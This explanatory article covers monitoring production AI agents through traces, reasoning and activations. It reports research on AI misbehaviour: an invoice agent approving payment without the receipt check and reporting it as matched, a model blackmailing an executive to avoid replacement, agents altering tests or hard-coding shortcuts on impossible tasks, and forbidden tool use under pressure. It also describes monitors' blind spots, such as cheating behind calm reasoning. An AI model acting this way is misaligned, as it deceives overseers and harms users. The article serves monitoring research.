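# Monitoring production AI agents beyond their output text

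## What is recorded of a working agent, and what is not

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return until it has a result to hand over. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, prepare insurance paperwork and check bills. Monitoring an agent means collecting evidence, while it works or afterwards, about whether it does the job properly.

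Most of the evidence that companies collect about an agent comes from its output text, which is what it writes for its user. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents for real use. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% had another language model grade them, and 39% did both. The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own contacts, but nothing in it suggests that firms commonly monitor much beyond output text. Output text is also the least complete record of what an agent did. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an internal state can push its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards cheating even while the model's written reasoning still reads as calm.

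### One invoice, four layers of record

Invoice matching is a useful example because it is routine and common. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent for it as item 139 in a catalogue of business agents. In a three-way match, the agent compares the order, the supplier's invoice and the goods receipt that the warehouse filed on delivery. It approves payment if they agree and otherwise passes the invoice to a person.

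Suppose a firm ordered 40 chairs at $120 each and the warehouse received 36. The supplier bills $4,800 for all 40. The agent reads the invoice with a text-recognition tool, queries the database for the order, and finds 40 chairs at $120. It then queries the database for the goods receipt, but the query times out, and so does a second attempt. The agent sets the invoice to "approved" and writes to the accounts team: "Invoice matches order and receipt. Approved for payment."

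That message is the entire output text, and the agent would have written exactly the same words if it had checked properly.

The agent's actions and the tool results form another layer, which shows the fault directly: two failed receipt queries, no successful one, and a call that changed the invoice's status. Engineers call the logged sequence of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results on one task a trace. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, built an invoice system of roughly this kind and ran it on 1,980 synthetic test cases; most models needed between eight and ten steps per case. A small open model, qwen2.5:7b, sometimes replied with a payment amount and an invoice number without making the database query that the step required. The reply looked like a result, so the error was visible only from the missing call. Qwen2.5:7b is a weak model that completed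 about 57% of the tasks, while GPT-4.1 and the larger qwen2.5:32b completed all of them, and every model in the test is now old. But a stronger model that skipped a step would leave the same kind of gap in its trace.

Another layer is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In the chair case, it might read "Receipt lookup failed twice. Order and invoice totals agree, so I will treat the match as complete," or just "Totals agree. Approve." Both fit the same actions, but a reader would learn of the shortcut only from the first. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) treats this layer as the key to diagnosing failures, because an agent's reasoning often names the document or instruction that it follows. In its system, a language model receives the user's complaint and the full trace, then works backwards from the final response to the earliest step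 that does not fit. On 60 synthetic traces of failed conversations, it picked the right step 72.7% of the time. The method needs a user's correction, though, and a supplier who has been paid for four chairs too many may not send one.

The last layer consists of activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token before any text appears.

### How a model produces a token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins by looking up a list of numbers for every token in its input. In the example sizes that *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives, the vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens and each token gets a list of about 768 numbers; larger models use longer lists. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic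 Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step, with some details left out, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is a token's list after layer l. The attention part of the layer produces a(l), using information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network produces f(l), working on each token's list separately. So by the middle of the stack, the list for the word "receipt" can carry information about the two timeouts earlier in the text as well as about the word itself.

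After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by a large matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "activations" and "representations" interchangeably for the intermediate lists.

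Suppose the agent is about to write its verdict, and only "approved" and "held" have any real chance, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, "approved" has a probability of 82% and "held" 18%. The agent samples "approved", and the text contains only that word, so it would be the same if the probability had been 99%.

A model computes its activations before it produces the next token. Because the lists of activations have the same shape at every layer, researchers can apply the model's final matrix to each layer's list and get a provisional prediction of that token. *RomanLens* (2025) describes this technique, called the logit lens.

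For other properties, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. To build the simplest kind, they collect activations from runs with and without the property, such as runs where the agent did or did not treat a failed check as passed, and fit one weight to each activation value. The score for a new run is the weighted sum of its values. A high score is evidence that the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

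Researchers can use steering to test whether a direction, a fixed list of numbers, helps cause a behaviour. They add the direction to the model's activations while it runs and see whether the behaviour changes. If the agent skips the receipt more often when they add the direction and less often when they subtract it, the direction helps cause the skipping.

Activations take up a lot of space, so firms have an obvious reason not to store them. For example, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in each layer produces about 92 million numbers over a run of 10,000 tokens. Firms that use closed models don't normally receive activations at all. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models.

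### What companies log today

Engineers use the term "observability" for the routine recording of a running system. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists traces of every model call and tool call, along with metrics on cost, latency, success rate and tool usage. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) finds that commercial and open-source tools record much the same data, and that most add functions such as automated evaluation.

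How much detail a log holds depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for such logs. Its draft standard for calls to language models, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers the model's name, the number of tokens in and out, the type of any error and the name of any tool. Instructions, inputs and outputs are off by default because they are large and often sensitive, and the arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. The project's software also has a type for reasoning content, so a log can hold the chain of thought where the model returns it. The standard lists no attribute for activations in a model call.

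These defaults affect which faults a log can reveal. In the chair case, a default log of the tool calls would contain both timeouts, and a one-line rule (no approval without a successful receipt lookup) would catch the fault. But if the lookup had worked and returned 36 chairs, and the agent had approved the invoice anyway, the default log would show only successful calls. The number 36 would be in the tool result, which the log omits unless someone chooses to include it.

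This sort of observability helps engineers answer operational questions, such as which tool failed, how long a task took and what it cost. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also include fields for the agent's version, the model that the firm requested and the model that answered, which helps when behaviour shifts after an update. A team writing for CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes using such data to raise an alert when a session costs some multiple of the agent's rolling average, to block identical consecutive tool calls, and to run an automated review of finished sessions so that people need to read only the anomalous ones. The account gives no figures, but the cost alarm makes sense because every turn of an agent stuck in a loop adds to the bill. The alarm would not catch an agent that skips a check, since skipping adds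 no cost. The team also wants to know whether the agent did what it said it did, and to find that out, somebody has to compare the output text with the trace.

Simple rules applied to traces can catch failures, but they also flag some runs that don't need to be stopped. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports that lightweight signals exposed unstable tools and stalled runs while the agent was still working. Some of the flagged runs recovered by themselves, so the paper advises against using warnings as automatic stops. Its evidence comes from one agent configuration on one benchmark. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), rules found all 48 faults planted in 30 synthetic traces and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. On real workloads, however, a limit on the number of tool calls also flagged runs that legitimately needed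 many tools.

Automated grading is used for what rules can't check, and its results depend heavily on what the grader is given. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a trace-aware grader, a language model that receives the question, the tool trace and the answer, with a trace-blind grader that receives only the question and the answer. In the chair case, a trace-blind grader would receive a well-formed verdict and have nothing to check it against.

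Access to the trace does not make grading reliable either. Across 1,917 traces, the trace-aware grader accepted 6.4% of answers as resting on evidence in the trace, while *AgentLTL*'s own automatic check accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the traces, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected from random verdicts at those rates. On TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark in which a model must find the errors in an agent's trace, the best model scored roughly 11%, according to *Parsing the Stream*, though newer models may well do better. Cost also limits grading, because a firm may have thousands of long traces to grade again after each change of prompt or model, according to *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026). The same paper notes that an early mistake in reasoning may surface only later, as a tool failure, which a rule would attribute to the tool.

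### Measuring a monitor

The chair case could be a simple error. But if the firm scored its agent by the share of invoices closed without human help, and the agent approved the invoice because approval would raise its score, that would be reward hacking, which means passing a test or scoring well without doing the intended task. The output text is a poor place to look for reward hacking because the score is usually based on that text.

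A monitor for such behaviour, whether a rule, a grader or a probe, typically scores each run and raises an alarm above some threshold. For example, a monitor might score ten runs. In two of them, the agent approved an invoice without seeing a receipt, and the scores are 0.9 and 0.6. In the other eight, the agent worked properly, and the scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the monitor flags one of the two harmful runs, a detection rate of 50%, and one of the eight harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 raises the detection rate to 100% and, with these scores, does not change the false-alarm rate.

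AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless cases without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten runs give 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. The harmful run at 0.9 scores above all eight harmless runs and the one at 0.6 scores above seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Even with this high AUROC, a firm that wanted to catch both harmful runs would have to accept an alarm on one harmless run in eight, which is 125 needless reviews a day if there are a thousand harmless runs a day.

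The detection rate also applies to the agent's own work of checking invoices. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores agents on 60 invoices and weights the detection rate, which is the share of faulty invoices the agent flags, equally with overall accuracy, because a missed fault is the costly error for an accounts department.

Besides the text of individual runs, a company can track three things over time. Conditions are circumstances of a run that may change how the agent behaves, such as repeated tool failures, a shrinking budget or lost context. Competency is how often an agent does a defined kind of task correctly over repeated measurements. For example, Mercor ran every model on every task eight times for *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, because accounting work has to be right every time. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it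 is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the invoices it calls 90% certain should prove correct.

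## The desperation experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's interpretability team found that a model can cheat while its reasoning appears calm. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm, then steered the model along them. The two case studies that matter most for monitoring are a test in which the model can blackmail someone and a set of coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes both.

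Such directions are to be expected because a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and representing emotions helps it do that. An angry customer, for example, writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Later training teaches the model to answer as an assistant, and in that role it may still use what it learned about how people behave under pressure. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

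### How the team built the vectors

The team began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences one of the emotions. It wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in total. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion was there.

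They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the opening words may not yet reveal the emotion. Finally, they averaged the results across each emotion's 1,200 stories to get one list of numbers per emotion.

Such a list also reflects whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove this, the team subtracted the average over all the emotions:

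v(desperate) = mean activations on desperate stories − mean activations over all emotions

Some differences unrelated to emotion remained. The team therefore ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the directions in which those activations varied most, and kept enough to account for half of the variance. It then removed these directions from every emotion vector. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without this last step.

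As a toy example, suppose activations had only two numbers and there were only three emotions, with average activations of (6, 4) for desperate, (2, 5) for calm and (4, 3) for proud. The overall average is (4, 4), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) for desperate and (−2, 1) for calm. If neutral text varies only in the second number, the team sets that number to zero in every vector, so calm becomes (−2, 0), the exact opposite of desperate.

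The researchers used each vector both to steer the model and as a probe that measures how active an emotion is at a given token. They derived these probes from stories about emotions, whereas other researchers train probes on examples of cheating. They express steering strength as a fraction of the activations' typical length at the steered layer, so a strength of 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as a typical activation. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

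### Whether the vectors track anything

Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on text that illustrates its emotion. When the team applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves, the "desperate" vector raised the scores of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" and lowered those of "pleased" and "enjoying".

Those results could still mean that the vectors respond to emotional vocabulary. To rule this out, the team wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* gives the range as 500 to 16,000 milligrams. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's answer and the "calm" vector less active. In a related prompt, the researchers compared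 1,000 with 8,000 milligrams layer by layer. The early layers showed no systematic difference between the two doses, but the later layers, which combine the number with the words around it, did. Since the digit 8 is not alarming by itself, the vectors' activity must depend on what the sentence means.

The preference experiment tested whether the vectors also affect what the model chooses. The team wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They offered the model every pair in both orders, a total of 4,032 questions, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The team then measured how strongly each emotion vector activated while the model read about each activity. Stronger activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with higher scores (0.71), and stronger activation of the "hostile"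 vector with lower ones (−0.74).

The researchers next tested steering by splitting the activities into two halves and adding an emotion vector, at strength 0.5, only while the model read the activities in one half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain turns an even match into one that the stronger side wins about 77% of the time. Across the 35 emotions tested, the vectors' steering effects agreed closely with their original correlations (r = 0.85).

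A model's preference for activities that go with pleasant emotions is not very surprising. The correlation of r = 0.85 also shows that readings from an undisturbed model predicted fairly well what would happen when someone intervened. A monitor only takes readings, so it depends on that link holding for cheating as well as for stated preferences.

### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's email that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

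The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read other people's desperate messages, such as the executive begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its own reasoning, and peaked when the model considered the seven minutes remaining and decided on blackmail. Activation returned to normal when the model resumed sending routine email.

Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Two later papers by outside researchers put the highest rate at 72% and the lowest at 0%, but they describe the steering differently. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) attributes the 72% to adding "desperate" alone, while *Do Large Language Models Have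 Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) attributes it to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm".

The test used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the company says the released version rarely blackmails. The 22% figure therefore doesn't indicate how a deployed agent behaves. However, the test does show that one internal direction can shift a serious decision.

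Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that the full paper reports a lower blackmail rate after steering towards either "happy" or "sad". So in this test, a monitor that measured only how negative the model's state was would have been a poor predictor of blackmail.

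### Coding tasks with no honest solution

The coding tasks come closer to what companies use agents for. Each has requirements that no legitimate solution can meet, but the model can pass by exploiting the tests. In Anthropic's example, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that relied on it.

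Such a shortcut can work if, for example, every test list is evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8. A program can then add the first and last numbers, multiply by the length of the list and halve the result, which gives the correct total of 20 without reading the numbers in between. This program would pass every test but could give a user with an unevenly spaced list the wrong total. For 2, 4, 6, 9, it returns 22 instead of 21.

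Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating. It fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering across a set of similar tasks again gave evidence of a causal effect, because adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Anthropic plots the cheating rate against steering strength but does not state the rates in the text.

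### Cheating behind composed reasoning

When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model cheated more, and its text included outbursts in capitals, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. When they added the "desperate" vector, cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning read as methodical. This is a little surprising, because the "desperate" vector itself raises the scores of words like "urgent".

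The cases in which the model cheated in a composed tone came from steered runs, where the researchers changed the activations from outside. They are therefore limited evidence about ordinary runs, in which whatever raises the "desperate" reading also shapes the words that follow, and the reading and the tone may match much more often. The experiment shows that the reading can be high while the text stays calm. But the paper reports this only as happening "in some cases", without a rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how often an undisturbed agent cheats in an even tone.

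The text also contained more evidence of cheating than the headline result suggests, because the shortcut was visible in the code even though the text showed no emotion. A reviewer who tried the function on an uneven list would have caught it, however calmly the model had explained it. The invoice agent's skipped receipt check also shows in the trace, whatever the tone of the reasoning. The result is therefore strong evidence against monitors that scan the chain of thought for signs of distress, but very little evidence against monitors that check what the agent did.

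Reading the activations could still give an earlier warning. In the coding example, the "desperate" vector was rising before there was any cheating for a reviewer to find. An agent that can send a payment or delete a file may do damage before anyone reads the trace, so even a few steps of notice would be useful.

### The vectors follow the passage, not a mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are "local". They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting state like a person's desperation. While the model writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's own when the story ends.

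One experiment used prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit the reply, such as an angry complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings at the start of the assistant's turn (r = 0.11). The readings at the start of the assistant's turn predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

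Earlier context still affects how the model processes later text. In another pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately and then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. Activity in the later layers still differed between the two prompts during the description of the party. But the team found no lasting pattern of activity that stored the assistant's emotional state. The model can instead use attention to draw on earlier tokens and recompute the relevant emotion when needed. This also explains how a local reading can climb during a coding task, because each new attempt follows a longer record of failures.

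Locality makes a deployed monitor harder to design. The team wrote one test prompt, from an unemployed user with an eviction notice, to evoke desperation without naming it, and the vectors picked up such implied emotions. An agent that handles insurance claims or overdue bills routinely reads similar messages. A monitor that covered the whole trace would raise alarms about the customers' emotions. Restricting it to the tokens the agent writes would help, but it could still raise a false alarm when the agent drafts a letter in a customer's voice.

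Averaging the reading over a whole run can hide a short rise. If the reading rises by 5 units for 20 tokens in a run of 10,000, the average rises by only 0.01. A monitor for these vectors would have to look for short peaks or compare similar points in successive attempts.

### Attempts on other models

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the cheating result outside Anthropic. It used three open-weight models: Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. The researchers followed Anthropic's method to build a desperation vector and a broader "task badness" vector. For the task badness vector, the models wrote 1,774 stories and dialogues in which 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering a backup, went either well or badly. None of the stories mentions cheating.

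The researchers' main test asks the model to repair software whose tests contradict each other, without changing the tests. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible. They counted a run as cheating when the model altered a test. Qwen's cheating rate depended on how strongly they steered with task badness, as the table shows for two such tasks. A dash marks a strength with no stated rate.

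| Steering strength | Task with 97% cheating unsteered | Task with 41% cheating unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

Adding desperation alone had a similar effect, raising the 41% cheating rate to 83% at a strength of +0.25. Subtracting it had a weaker effect, lowering the 97% rate only to 64% at −0.25. Part of that drop may not be specific to desperation, because subtracting an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, lowered the rate to 83%, while subtracting a random direction left it unchanged. Subtracting the emotional part of task badness, a blend of desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, cut cheating to 33%. For Qwen, a mixture of negative emotions mattered more than desperation alone.

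The other models responded less uniformly. On the contradictory tests, steering with task badness moved Gemma's cheating rate from 42% up to 56% or down to 20%. On a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, steering with task badness or desperation made no difference. The instructions were ambiguous about whether copying was allowed, and the researchers suspect that the state matters only when the model treats the act as forbidden. GPT-OSS, which they tested on programming problems with a forbidden answer function, cheated less when they subtracted task badness but did not cheat more when they added it.

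In these experiments, Qwen's task-badness reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' length over the ten turns before it cheated. Steering at a strength of 0.25 adds 25%, roughly ten times the natural rise. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. The Claude results also leave open how much desperation affects behavior without steering, since a large artificial increase can reveal a cause that makes little difference at its natural size.

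The composed tone did not carry over to Qwen in the same form. When the researchers added task badness, Qwen wrote more about frustration and going in circles. In an excerpt from an unsteered run on the task where it nearly always cheated, Qwen wrote in an even tone that the test seemed to contain a typo and named the value it considered wrong. One excerpt can't establish a pattern, but a reader of that reasoning would have known which part of the test to check.

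Other replications tested the vectors rather than the cheating. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 171 vectors in two small open models from the published description, because Anthropic had released no code. In Claude, the main axis along which the vectors differ correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). The correlations in the small models were 0.76 and 0.83. The match with intensity ratings was weaker in the small models, at 0.45 or less compared with 0.66 in Claude, and depended heavily on which model had written the stories. The team ran no steering tests.

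Jeong steered nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, and an independent classifier found the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. But Anthropic's method of extracting emotion vectors worked less well at this size. The vectors for opposites such as happy and sad did not point in opposing directions in any of the small models. Some models also produced nonsense under stronger steering. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports selective steering effects with vectors taken from images.

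Directions for emotions therefore seem common in language models, and their link to cheating is not unique to Claude. The strength of that link depends on the model and the task, so a company cannot assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next.

### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that the internal representations help to produce. The Decoder reports that after publication, critics on social media accused the company of treating software as if it were human. Anthropic had anticipated this criticism. It argues that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects, and that people who refuse to use any such terms may miss important behaviour.

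The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that the term is too strong. In their account, emotions help a creature interpret its situation and also reorganise how it processes everything else. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for a while. They grant that Claude's vectors do some of the interpreting, but they see no reorganisation, because the model's computation has the same fixed structure at every step. They also note that brain studies have not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the stored meaning of a word than like fear.

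Adding a vector could in principle change what the model attends to, even though the sequence of operations stays the same, because each layer calculates its attention weights from the activations. This weakens the argument from fixed structure. Williams points out that the Anthropic team did not test for effects on attention, memory or judgement. The Qwen results do show a change that lasts over many steps. With the task badness vector added, the model recognised the contradictory tests as often as before but gave up sooner on honest repairs.

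Williams, a philosopher, asks whether the vectors function as pleasant and unpleasant states. Such states should motivate whoever has them to seek more or less of something. The evidence that the vectors do this is thin, because the team never steered along the pleasant–unpleasant axis itself. Such states should also belong to someone, but the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. This overlap would also occur if the vectors encoded something like beliefs about a character's emotions, which the model then acts out when the character is the assistant.

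Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the representations influence behaviour but denies that this makes the model an emotional agent. On this account, a model trained on human writing learns how fear, anger and shame relate to one another and uses those relationships to predict text, so changing the representation would be expected to change the text. Zare also points out that nobody has systematically tested whether the readings stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. This matters in practice because a monitor whose score changed with the phrasing of an invoice query would be hard to trust.

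None of these critics disputes that steering changed how often the model cheated or blackmailed. Monitoring depends on that result and on the quality of the readings, and it would work equally well if the vectors were numbered instead of named after emotions. But an engineer who sees an emotion name may expect a mood that builds up and persists, which the locality results contradict. Williams adds that the triggers for dangerous behaviour would differ depending on whether the model was role-playing or had genuine emotions, so the dispute is somewhat relevant to which situations to monitor.

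### Monitoring in deployment, and the warning about suppression

Anthropic proposes measuring the vectors during training and deployment. A spike in desperation or panic would serve as an early warning and prompt closer scrutiny of the model's output. Anthropic argues that desperation may precede many kinds of misbehaviour, including some that a list of known kinds would miss.

The proposal included no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The nearest figures are for task badness in Qwen, from 96 runs on contradictory tests, 48 with cheating and 48 without. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the rise in the reading before the cheat separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The level of the reading was much less useful, because an alarm set at the level where some runs cheated would also have gone off in 73% of the runs without cheating. Those runs were failing at an impossible task,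 so the false-alarm rate on routine work should be lower. In GPT-OSS, readings were similarly high in honest failures and cheating runs.

The desperation reading is therefore a weak alarm for cheating. It may be better at showing that a task is going badly, which would help a firm decide which runs a person should review. But the firm could often learn the same thing by counting failed tool calls in the trace, which doesn't require access to activations. It would take a different kind of experiment to show how an agent's behaviour changes when the failures themselves change and nobody manipulates the activations directly.

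Anthropic also warns developers against training models to suppress emotional expression. Such training might teach a model to mask the underlying representations without removing them, and the company fears that this concealment could spread to other behaviour. The steering experiments do not test that prediction, but if it is right, calm-sounding reasoning alongside a high "desperate" reading could become common in ordinary runs. Anthropic would rather add more training text that shows people staying resilient under pressure.

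The Qwen experiments showed that suppressing the state itself carries a separate risk. At a strength of −0.5, the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a message saying it had failed. This damage barely showed on standard benchmarks. Scores on school mathematics fell by 5.8 points, and the model still solved the honest version of the same repair in all 20 attempts. An invoice agent with this fault would treat a timed-out receipt query as successful.

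## Agents under failing tests, deadlines and impossible tasks

In Anthropic's coding tasks, activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, and a company can count failures even when it cannot measure that activation. Other circumstances that make cheating more likely may be just as easy to log. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "agentic pressure" for what builds up as an agent loses options and resources while the consequences of failure get worse. The paper defines this pressure by the agent's situation, not as a psychological state, so signs of it should appear in the agent's trace.

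To find out which circumstances matter, researchers vary the situation and count how often the agent misbehaves.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, if the specification implies that a function returns 4, the altered test requires 5. In a "conflicting" version, the tests require both. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so any agent that passed had cheated.

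GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks with one altered test value and 54% of those with conflicting tests, in a set of 349 repairs to real open-source software. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote a special case for the tested input or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

The researchers then changed the agents' working conditions. The table shows cheating rates on conflicting tests; the contest problems come from the other benchmark.

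| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
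| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, software repairs | average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The looser instructions only forbade changes to the tests, while the stricter ones also told the agent to stop and explain any flaw. Agents could hand over a task by submitting a fixed phrase, and the harness then ended the run. This option worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer tasks honestly. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss, though agents could still write special cases for them.

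Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were easier in their original form, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. A firm would therefore learn little about cheating from an estimate of task difficulty.

These models are now old, and newer ones may behave better. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave seven of the conflicting repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 46 runs with no added social pressure, no agent edited a protected test. When a forged message claimed that a person had authorised the edit, agents made it in 3 of 52 runs. But Zhang told the agents that the tests were contradictory and let them stop, refuse or escalate, which would probably have reduced cheating in the older models too. The count includes only edits to tests, so it would miss a special case added to the program.

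### Deadlines, threats and targets

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) puts agents under pressure through messages. In each of 979 scenarios, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same job, and its instructions state what harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, financial losses or shrinking computing resources. In the deadline messages, the time left falls from more than six months to less than an hour.

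Across 12 models, average use of the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure messages to 46.9% with them. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 37.1% to 79.0%. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they almost always answered, correctly, that they were not.

Part of the rise may come from longer exposure. Without messages, an agent has at most 12 turns in which to misuse the tool, but with all of them it has up to 156, and a single misuse at any point counts. GPT-4o misused the tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had that same chance at each of the 13 levels, including the one without pressure, its chance of at least one misuse would be

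1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 ≈ 47%

The benchmark found 46.1%. The calculation treats the levels as independent, so it probably overstates the effect of repetition, since an agent that refuses once is likely to refuse again. Over 90% of GPT-4o's misuses came directly after a pressure message, which suggests the messages had some effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, far below the observed 77.8%, so repetition alone cannot explain its rise. The average increase of 28 points is still not a clean measure of pressure's effect.

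Performance targets can also conflict with rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tied each agent's performance to a business indicator. Violation rates varied widely by model, from 0.0% to 62.8% across the 12 tested, and most models reached at least 25%.

### Instructions to keep going

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It contains 97 scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule, set in simulated organisations with internal documents, chat and work tools. In one, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. No approver is available, so the agent has to leave the task unfinished to comply.

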